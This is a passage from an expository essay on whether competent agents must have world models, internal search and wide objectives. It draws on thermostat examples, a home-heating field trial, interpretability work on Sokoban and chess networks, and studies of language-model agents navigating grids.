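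|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a furnace lights on 80 percent of attempts. The investigator gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the furnace lights at most r times in 100 attempts, or it lights more than r times. The agent's actions show which it is pursuing. An optimal agent pursues "more than r" when r is below 80 and "at most r" when r is 80 or higher. The investigator raises r until the agent switches, and so learns how reliable the furnace is.

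The error bound is fairly small for a competent agent. If P is 0.8, n is 101 and the agent achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.063. An agent that achieves only 10 percent of the best possible rate has the same bound if it does so for goals of up to 801 steps. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01, the first agent's bound is 0.016, which is larger than P itself.

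The bound is useless when n is 1 because it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that this reflects a real difference between agents. An agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the state right after its next action, yet have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. It only has to pick the action most likely to work, however likely that is. For example, turning on the heater may be the best way to warm a room whether it lights 60 percent of the time or 99 percent. Thermostats fit this case well because they respond to the current error and do not carry out sequences of sub-goals.

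Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer sequences.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the information needed for a world model, but not that the agent uses it to predict anything. A huge table that listed the better side of every bet would also contain information about the furnace's reliability. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent plans with the model. They also leave open what an agent must learn when it can't see the full state of the world, as in most real buildings. The theorem is still the best support for the claim that competence requires a model,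 because it proves that a policy that succeeds at varied tasks must contain information about what actions do.

### A thermostat with a camera

A thermostat could keep a room's temperature steadier if it had a model to plan with. Suppose it had a camera and a supercomputer, and was trained to predict the next temperature and the next image. It might learn that when cocktail glasses appear, a party is about to start and the guests will warm the room. It could then simulate the next hour under many heater settings and choose the one that keeps the temperature steadiest.

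Suppose the party will add 10 degrees, the room has no air conditioning, and the loss is the squared distance from the set point before the party plus the squared distance during it. An ordinary thermostat keeps the room at the set point until the guests arrive, for a loss of 0² + 10² = 100. Letting the room get 2 degrees too cool beforehand reduces the loss to 2² + 8² = 68, and 5 degrees is best, with a loss of 50. If half of this cooling has worn off by the time the party starts, the best choice is 4 degrees, with a loss of 4² + 8² = 80. The planner therefore has to know how quickly the room warms up again, as well as that cocktail glasses mean a party is coming.

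A thermostat made of a metal strip and a pair of electrical contacts controls a room well enough on most evenings. A model is useful only when it predicts a change early enough to adjust the heater in advance. A reflex could also make that adjustment. The rule "when cocktail glasses appear, lower the set point by 5 degrees" would work as well as the model at the party, but it would also cool the room the next morning while somebody washed the glasses.

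### Search compressed into a rule

The cocktail rule is a problem for the claim that predictions are useful only to an agent that compares options, because a person or training process could have compared the options beforehand and kept only the result. The rule "start at four if p > 2/c" likewise replaces a comparison of two expected losses.

One weakness of such rules is that they depend on the options available when someone worked them out. Suppose a new heater can run on low all night for 2 units of fuel and keep the room warm even in frost. With a 30 percent chance of frost and c = 10, the old rule still starts the old heater at four and uses 3 units. A planner only has to add the new heater to its list of options and predict the result.

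Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training might favour search. A policy that copes with many situations may be very complex, while a search procedure and an objective can describe the same behaviour more briefly. Training tends to produce simpler networks, so it might produce one that searches. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, replies that a short program can still take a lot of computation to run. Its example is bogosort, a very short program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Sorting ten different items this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

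A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass from input to output. The post's example is a network limited to 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. If the network uses some of that computation to try out options, it has less for producing a good direct response. The post therefore predicts that training will usually produce something closer to "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", except on tasks with few shortcuts, such as solving randomly generated mazes. Its argument is only about search, so it leaves open that training might produce feedback controllers, even ones with several levels.

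In the replies, readers disagreed about what counts as search. Wentworth counts any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a good plan. He points out that people solving hard problems spend most of their time on sub-problems, abstractions and analogies, and little on listing possible actions. The post's author agreed that people work this way but called it "not very search-like", because they test perhaps a few dozen options while a route-finding algorithm tests millions. Wentworth's definition more or less guarantees that an agent that solves many new kinds of problems is searching. This makes it easier to argue that competence requires search, but we learn less from that conclusion about what happens inside the agent.

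Another reader thought search was central to human abilities. The author replied that humans succeed mainly because of accumulated culture, not because individuals are especially good at search. The reader agreed that culture matters but argued that no bundle of heuristics could build a steam engine without a very long process of trial and error. By the end, both suspected they disagreed mostly about the definition of search.

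The game-playing program AlphaZero shows how search and rules can work together. It examines tens of thousands of positions before each move, and its policy network is trained to imitate the results of these searches. The network alone can then suggest good moves immediately. People also disagreed in the replies about whether the network does this by running a search of its own.

The argument from limited computation is plausible, but neither side offered measurements of what training tends to produce. The argument also applies best to a single pass through a network, and an agent that can write out its reasoning before acting can do more computation. Researchers have since found evidence of planning inside some game-playing networks, so training does sometimes produce it. The case that competence requires search is still weaker than the case that it requires a world model, because no comparable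 theorem rules out a compressed alternative to search.

### A trial in an occupied house

A field trial in an old, occupied house in Indiana offers some practical evidence. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared two advanced controllers with the existing thermostat. The house had a heat pump and a less efficient electric backup heater.

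Both advanced controllers planned, although the paper's title suggests a contest between a learned policy and a planner. Each used model predictive control with a simple model of the house, looking 24 hours ahead and replanning every hour. Engineers fitted the first controller's model by hand. The second controller fitted its model automatically from a month of records, and kept adjusting both the model and the weights in its objective while in use.

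| | Existing thermostat | Planner fitted by hand | Planner that learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved, same outdoor temperature | – | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved, same indoor–outdoor difference | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Estimated share of people who would be uncomfortable | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Estimated days of work to fit to a new house | – | 5 | 2 |

The first row of savings overstates the planners' advantage because they kept the house cooler. The thermostat was set to 21 degrees throughout, while the planners aimed for 20 during the day and 18 at night. The second row adjusts for this, and there the learning planner's advantage is uncertain, ranging from 1 percent worse than the thermostat to about 15 percent better. The comparison is also imperfect because the learning planner ran in early 2025 and the other two ran in the winter of 2022–23.

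The learning planner also learned a partly wrong model, in which sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues think one reason is that they did not vary the heating enough for the planner to learn its effects. The supercomputer thermostat would have the same difficulty, and would sometimes have to try settings that looked worse to improve its model. The planner still saved energy, so a model can be useful even if it is partly wrong.

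Both planners may have been better than the thermostat because they planned, but the trial can't show that planning was necessary. Mulayim and colleagues also list an earlier 30-day test in Switzerland of a model-free policy trained in a simulator. The policy had no separate planning step, and it saved 26 to 32 percent without reducing comfort. The two results are not directly comparable because the buildings, heating systems and baselines differed. But the Swiss test suggests that a model can be useful mainly during training.

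Planning also has to be worth the expense. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's work could cost over $1,000, as much as a typical home would save in several years.

### How wide the objective has to be

If an agent does compare options, it needs a way to score them, and if it acts in the world, it will usually need to score its effects on the world. But the scores can be very narrow. The hand-fitted planner in Indiana scored only the next 24 hours, adding up the price of electricity, a charge for peak power and a penalty for each degree away from the target. Preparing for a power cut next week or keeping the house next door comfortable would not improve its score.

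Planning further ahead does not by itself widen an agent's objective. An agent that can complete a sequence of 100 sub-goals must account for how early actions affect later ones, but its goal may still end with the hundredth. It also does not need a lasting objective of its own. The agents that Richens and colleagues describe receive each goal as an input, and they must be as good at making the furnace fail as at making it light. To do this, they need to know how the furnace works, but they do not need to prefer either outcome.

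The case that competence requires an objective of wide scope is therefore weaker than the case that it requires search. Some tasks might encourage such an objective, for example if training rewarded an agent for results that appeared only months later and in many places. But the objective would then result from that particular training rather than from competence in general.

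## What has been found inside trained game-playing networks

The best-studied network that learned to plan is a small one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Its designers did not give it a world model or a search procedure. Other researchers later found stored plans inside it and traced many of the steps it uses to build them, so the evidence that it plans no longer comes only from its behaviour.

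### A network that pushes boxes

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and an 8 by 8 playing area.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the copy of the network that researchers now understand best. The network gained 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. Solving a four-box level in 30 moves, without taking any box off its target, earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. The network loses 1 point for ten wasted moves, but a push that makes the level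 unsolvable forfeits the 10 points for finishing.

The design comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). The network has about 1.28 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each of its three layers stores 32 grids of values, called channels, with one value for every square of the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, for nine steps of computation in sequence. The stored values carry over to the next move. The network computes each square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights called kernels.

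Guez and colleagues judged the network by its behaviour. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of new levels from the easiest set. Although it had trained with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 percent with seven. When they made it stand still for up to 10 steps before its first move, it solved about 5 percent more levels of medium difficulty. A simple reflex would gain nothing from seeing the same board again, but a complicated one with a memory might, so these results didn't settle whether the network planned.

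### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own copy and tested it more directly. They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them.

To find plans, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's stored values. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which side. Each probe used only the 32 values that one layer stores for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes that used the board itself, so the network must already have computed much of the information about its later moves.

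Bush and colleagues then drew the predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In one level, a longer route replaced a direct one that was blocked. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the arrows came to match its later actions more closely. These observations are the evidence that the network evaluates its plans, and they are the weakest part of the test because they rely largely on selected examples.

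The strongest evidence is an experiment on 400 specially built levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in half the levels and for a box in the other half. Without intervention, the network took the short route. Bush and colleagues changed its stored values so that squares on the short route were marked "never" and the first square of the long route was marked as the next step. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route.

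| Route they changed | Success in layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

The stored plans therefore affect what the network does. They also appeared during training around when the network began to benefit from standing still.

At about the same time, Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans on much harder levels. Their probe predicted pushes 50 moves ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy. When they forced the network into a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan from the position it had reached. This recovery is expected of a system that steers toward an outcome and would be impossible for one that replays a stored list of moves.

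Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the network often walks in a circle before touching any box, usually within the first five moves, even though every move loses points. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Making the network wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7 percent. When they retrained the network with a "wait" action that had a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced much of its walking with waiting. Training apparently favoured losing a few tenths of a point in exchange for more computing time. This doesn't require the network to represent its own need to think, because a rule such as "keep walking while no path is complete" would have the same effect.

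### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, which they call path channels, a strong value on a square means that a box or the player will move from that square in a particular direction (or, in some channels, one of several directions). The other 37 include channels for object positions, channels for the next move, and 21 that they could not interpret.

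The network builds a plan roughly as follows.

1. When the board appears, kernels put values next to the boxes, the player and the targets. These are the beginnings of paths.
2. Other kernels extend each path by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so a path mostly turns when it can't go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend paths also carry these values back along a path that has hit an obstacle, which erases its last squares and lets another route grow.
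4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.
5. Further channels work out where the player must stand to make the pushes, and pick out the next move.

One level shows the third step. A path growing back from the target went straight on at a junction and ended at a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall, erasing the path as far as the junction, and a new branch grew the other way until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, this kind of intervention prevented the erasure in 85 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 49 percent in channels for imminent moves, probably because negative values there also have other uses.

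The network has separate channels for distant and imminent moves, so two boxes can use the same square at different times. For that square, the network can store "push right" for the first box and "push down" for the second, then transfer the second instruction to the channels for imminent moves once the first box has gone.

To test how much the network depends on the stored plan, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly cleared the information a group of channels had kept from earlier moves, while letting the network recompute what it could from the latest board. Clearing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, and clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels cleared doesn't fully explain the difference.

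The kernels amount to part of a world model. They encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and that a wall stops it. Model-free training produced this partial model because it helped the network score points.

The mechanism also explains why the network fails on big boards, because a path weakens as it grows. If each extension kept 90 percent of the previous strength, 35 percent would be left after 10 squares and 4 percent after 30. The original network cannot solve zigzag levels wider than 15 squares, but strengthening the relevant kernels by a factor of 1.2 let it solve ones up to 25 squares wide. The repair is good evidence for the account because the researchers used the account to predict it. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain what makes the network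 switch from one box to another, or why a small, seemingly irrelevant change to the board sometimes changes the plan.

### Whether it is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an explicit objective.

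The network does something like a search, in which several routes can be active at once and usually only one survives. When the researchers cut the kernels through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Their earlier study, from 2024, had concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in the full sense, which would mean generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the highest-valued one. A probe had failed to find a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The later study explains how routes compete, but it didn't find a separate step that scores their outcomes.

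It is even less clear whether the network has an explicit objective. The conference talk lists "sort of a value function" among its findings. Path strength works a little like a score, since targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network takes the strongest path. But it doesn't match the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for each move, because path strength does not take length into account. The network usually takes short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target.

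To separate the effect of a route's length from how soon it connects, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route because that one arrived with a stronger value. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter. The competition between routes therefore favours whichever connects soon and strongly, and does not appear to count the moves each route requires.

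The network also outputs an estimate of future reward. Training uses this estimate to adjust the weights, but it plays no part in choosing a move, so the network doesn't use it as an objective for selecting plans. The closest things to an explicit objective are the target markings on the board and the kernels that grow paths back from them. Moving a target will redirect the network, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains. The studies describe no comparable setting that would make the network do something else with the boxes, such as line them up along a wall.

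The network qualifies as a mesa-optimiser under a loose definition that counts path strengths as scores. It doesn't yet meet a strict definition, because nobody has found an objective separate from the machinery for building paths. It certainly does more than produce fixed responses, since it constructs routes for new boards, discards those that fail and acts on the result.

The network's aims are also very narrow. It has four possible moves and, in the usual evaluation, a limit of 120 steps. The plans researchers have read from it cover about 50 moves on a single board. If a level becomes unsolvable, the network walks in circles until time runs out. None of the channels with a known meaning represents anything beyond the puzzle. The uninterpreted channels could in principle represent something else, but clearing them along with the other non-path channels made little difference to performance.

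### Networks that keep learning

Before the Sokoban results, researchers looking for mesa-optimisers often pointed to networks of the kind Demski calls learners. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind described recurrent networks trained on many rounds of a slot-machine game. The odds changed from round to round, and the network received its previous choices and payouts as inputs. Even with its weights frozen, it tried different machines early in a round and then settled on the one that paid best. The researchers described the result as a new learning algorithm. Guez and colleagues cited this work as support for the idea that general recurrent networks can learn model-based behaviour. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered such networks the closest machine learning had come to mesa-optimisers.

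But a fixed rule with a small memory could improve in the same way. Suppose one machine pays 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and a network follows the rule "repeat a choice that paid, otherwise switch". The network wins half the time on its first pull and 82 percent of the time from the second pull on.

The 2018 results are therefore little evidence that a network searches or has an objective of its own. The Sokoban studies are much stronger evidence of planning because researchers examined the weights and changed the stored plans.

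### Looking ahead in chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a larger network, with 270 million parameters, to play chess. They trained it on about 15 billion evaluations of moves by Stockfish, a chess program that searches. The network, without a search procedure around it, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess. It can't have relied on memorised positions, since almost every game soon reaches a new one. It was weaker than Stockfish in a tournament among programs, where it rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711.

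The system described as "without search" still compares options one move deep. Its network predicts the chance of winning after a given move, and a short program around it checks every legal move and plays the one with the best prediction. The whole system is therefore a planner with an objective that people wrote. How the network arrives at its predictions remains unknown. It might look further ahead internally, or it might recognise features of the position that usually go with winning.

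In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. They studied the network without the engine's search. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate from h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 before it plays the knight move.

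To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the values for one square into a run on the original board. Copying the square of the later move, h4 in this example, lowered the probability of the right first move by an unusual amount. Across the whole set of puzzles, the average effect in one middle layer was enough to lower that probability from 50 to 13 percent. The most damaging of the 61 squares with no special role would, on average, have lowered it only to about 37 percent. They also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. A probe could read the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent in a network with random weights.

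The puzzles were limited to ones that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not, so the results don't show that Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also concern a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would make its look-ahead a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the evidence to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network considers alternative lines, though how it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

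In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down a newer Leela network into simpler components and found largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves. These pathways resemble a comparison of options, though some parallelism was to be expected because Leela's design already computes a separate score for each move, mainly from the squares where the piece starts and lands. In one position, the network gave only 28.8 percent to an immediate checkmate and 35.8 percent to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to a pathway that gave too much weight to defence.

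This kind of mistake is common in hard puzzles. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at a middle layer gave the right move, but the full computation gave a wrong one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working in these puzzles, but later layers overrode it, usually in favour of a quieter, safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal values to reduce its emphasis on the opponent's threats, Leela recovered the solution in 71.7 percent of these puzzles.

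The network's preference for safe moves seems to be a habit that works in most games and carries over to positions where it is wrong. Leela's network learns to imitate the choices of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the same puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 percent of its weight on the right move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right move rather than a safer one.

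This makes it hard to identify the network's goal. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 percent of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. The network thus contained a working look-ahead and a sound estimate of who was winning, but its choice of move followed neither. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move, and one who had watched only the moves might have concluded that the network could not find the solution. The full engine, which searches with the network's help, does find these moves if it has enough time, so the habit is much weaker in the engine as a whole than in the network.

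## Whether language-model agents hold goals or react to prompts

A language model extends a text, called the prompt, one token at a time. When it answers a single question, it gets no information about the effects of its answer, so there is no feedback loop. A language-model agent consists of a model and a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model writes. Suppose a homeowner tells such an agent to keep a room at 20 degrees and gives it tools for reading the thermometer, setting the heater and sending messages. The agent works as follows.

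1. The program builds a prompt from the instruction, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to read the thermometer.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result, say 17 degrees, to the record.
4. The program calls the model again with the longer record, and this time the model asks for more heat.
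5. The cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program stops it.

This loop senses and corrects, as a thermostat does, but it is less obvious where its set point is.

### Where a set point could sit

The prompt gives the target temperature as 20. If the homeowner changes it to 22, a competent agent will aim for 22, so the agent is at least as easy to retarget as a thermostat. The homeowner can also add a new quantity to control, such as humidity.

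The surrounding program can hold a set point too. It might call the model only when the reading leaves the range from 19 to 21, or keep calling it until the reading returns. A program for writing software might call a model repeatedly until the code passes its tests. The whole system then steers toward passing tests, even if the model would have stopped after one attempt. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) presents an agent design that separates the model from the loop, the memory and the tools.

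Finally, training may leave tendencies in the weights that affect every task, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. These could work as set points that no one wrote into the prompt.

In most language-model agents, pursuing a target depends on the prompt, the program and the weights. If an agent is told to hold a room at 20 degrees, the prompt contains the target, the weights determine how the agent turns the target and a temperature reading into an action, and the program repeats the process. An investigator can test how much each contributes by changing them separately. For example, they could delete the instruction halfway through a run but leave the record of past readings and actions. If the agent still holds the room at 20 degrees, it may have inferred the target from the record. If it stops, only the instruction was maintaining the target.

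*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes agents that people expect to keep working until a task is done, blocked, unsafe, beyond the agents' authority or no longer worth pursuing. It adds that working for a long time is not the same as agency in a stronger sense.

### Prediction with control added

In *Agency and Intentionality*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) defines agency by feedback. He starts from the observation that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation it might meet. Some organisms have instead evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it has only one means and so makes no decision about how to proceed. A planner that measures and replans is closer to what Tomasello describes.

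According to Spinuzzi (2023), Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* holds that agency concerns how organisms do things rather than which things they do. The book proposes that four types of agency appeared in turn among the ancestors of humans. Early vertebrates could pursue goals, early mammals developed what he calls intentional agency, early apes developed rational agency, and early humans began to act as joint agents. Tomasello's *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) suggests that AI research could learn from this sequence.

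On this definition, the same weights can be part of an agent in one setting and not in another. A model that answers a single question does not monitor anything. In the heating loop, the system has a goal in its prompt, a choice of means and a reading that shows whether the last action worked, so it has all three parts, at least in rough form.

One objection to saying that language-model agents hold goals is that the goals come from somebody else. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy. They note that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which choose only their sub-goals and plans, whereas animals also form and revise their final goals. This difference is real, but a feedback controller can also take its set point from outside. *Agency* (2024) represents action as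 nested control systems in which every level except the highest gets its goals from a higher one. A language-model agent can occupy a middle level. If told to keep a room at 20 degrees, it might set itself the sub-goal of finding out why the heater uses so much fuel.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more technical objection, based on how these systems came about. It argues that brains evolved to regulate behaviour, and that they make predictions in order to regulate it better. Language models first learn to predict records of human activity, and only later do engineers add control by connecting them to tools. The paper calls the result "Cartesian agency", after Descartes' division between mind and body, but it means only a division in software between the model that writes and the program that acts.

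The arrangement works because people produced those records while controlling things themselves. A repair manual already contains the results of many failed repairs, so a model trained on it need not repeat them. But everything the model learns about its situation has to reach it as text, and small changes in how the program formats that text can change the agent's behaviour even when the task is the same. The model may also predict the effects of its own actions poorly, because it learned from people's actions. If it learned to heat a building from the logs of a caretaker who never let the temperature drop below 18 degrees, it has no example of what to do at 12. One mistake can therefore take the agent into conditions where it makes more. Even if mistakes didn't make others more likely, an agent with a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step would have only about a 37 percent chance of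 getting through 100 steps without one.

The best reply is that the tools close the feedback loop. A thermostat and a furnace together form a feedback controller, even if they were made in different factories. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) models AI agents as parts of feedback loops and describes their agency by what they have authority to change, such as the controller's settings, its goals, the tools it uses or its structure. In this model, an agent's reasoning and tool use introduce delays, and its changes of strategy make the loop switch between controllers. As in any heating system, a delay can make the controller act on an outdated reading. An agent that thinks for ten minutes about a reading of 17 degrees may order more heat for a room that has already warmed up.

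*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* accepts much of this reply. It says that using a model as an agent turns text prediction into closed-loop control, and that developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, where the reward depends on what the model's own actions achieve. This training can move how the agent chooses tools, decides to stop and recovers from errors out of the program and into the weights. The paper predicts that this shift will continue, and warns that it leaves fewer settings outside the model for people to inspect. Its main criticism therefore applies better to agents made by wrapping a program around a text predictor than to models trained on the results of their own actions.

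The length of the tasks that agents complete suggests that they use feedback. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the horizon of the best model then available at about an hour, and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 1,000 tool calls and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time without correcting mistakes, an agent would need to get 99.93 percent of its calls right. It is more plausible that agents notice and repair many of their mistakes than that they are this accurate.

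However, these time horizons don't show whether the goal is in the model or its surroundings, because the program repeats the instruction at each call and a task with a checkable answer often provides good feedback along the way. Perrier (2025) doubts that language-model agents have enough continuity, persistence and consistency to justify calling them agents, and recommends measuring these properties before, during and after deployment.

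### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside such an agent, using GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model saw a complete grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It could reason in writing before each move. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

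The model played worse on harder grids. It made an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest, and 100 percent of the time on open floors but 66.6 percent in mazes. Reflecting a grid, rotating it, transposing it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference. A reflex such as "when in doubt, go right" would have done worse on some of these versions, so the model was responding to the layout of the task rather than to accidental features of the grid.

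Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In one kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch the key first. In another, there was no door, so the key was useless. A third kind had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. They compared this grid with the same grid without the key.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
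| Key needed for the door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equal routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model never failed when it needed the key, but it also picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. In the grids without a door, 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Some of that is probably chance, since in an open space two of the four directions usually bring the player closer to a given square. Such moves were also rare, as about 97 percent of moves in these grids were optimal. The grid with two routes also suggests a bias toward the key, because the model picked it up two thirds of the time, and a model without that bias should have done so about half the time.

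Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict between the goal in the prompt and associations from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. This fits a planner with cue-driven reflexes. A model that always walked straight toward the goal would not get through a locked door, because it has to fetch the key first. The fixed rule "if there is a key, fetch it" would always work at the door, but it would also make the model fetch the useless key, which it left alone in 83 percent of runs. The model therefore seems to work out what the task requires and usually suppress its tendency to fetch keys. The chess network Leela is similar, in that a habit of playing safe moves sometimes overrides its look-ahead.

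The researchers also looked for a map inside the model by training probes to predict what each grid square contained from the model's internal activity. A probe with a hidden layer got about 70 percent of squares right. On the grids where it did best, it reached 75.7 percent, compared with 39 percent for a linear probe. The decoded map showed the walls poorly and marked several neighbouring squares as possible locations of the player or the goal. But its best guess for each location was on average less than two steps from the truth, even on the largest grids.

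If the model acts on this map, some of its wrong moves on the real grid should make sense on the map. On average, 58 percent of the wrong moves did. This is suggestive, but a wrong move can also be right on a slightly inaccurate map by chance. Across all grid sizes, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 percent on the real grid, so the map predicted its behaviour slightly less well than the grid did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred map to a single location each for the player and the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, but allowing more locations also gives each move more ways to count as optimal.

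They also found signs of plans. A decoder that had to predict the next ten moves at once got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. But random guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. If each move repeats the last one 70 percent of the time, a decoder that gets the first move right 41.5 percent of the time and then just repeats it will get all five right about 10 percent of the time. The results are therefore much better evidence for a stored next move than for a stored route.

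After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the map recovered by the probes fell from 75 to 60 percent, while the model's next move became easier to read. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from describing the grid to selecting an action.

Nobody has yet shown that the map or the plans cause the moves. The researchers replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the player or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is much like giving the model another grid. In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could redirect a network by editing its stored plan on a few squares.

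### Ability and effort

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be using the abilities it has. Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how well a goal predicts a system's actions, so it mixes the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

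goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A random pair averages 15 centimetres. If a model measures blocks well enough to reach 16.8, but its towers average 16.2, it scores (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

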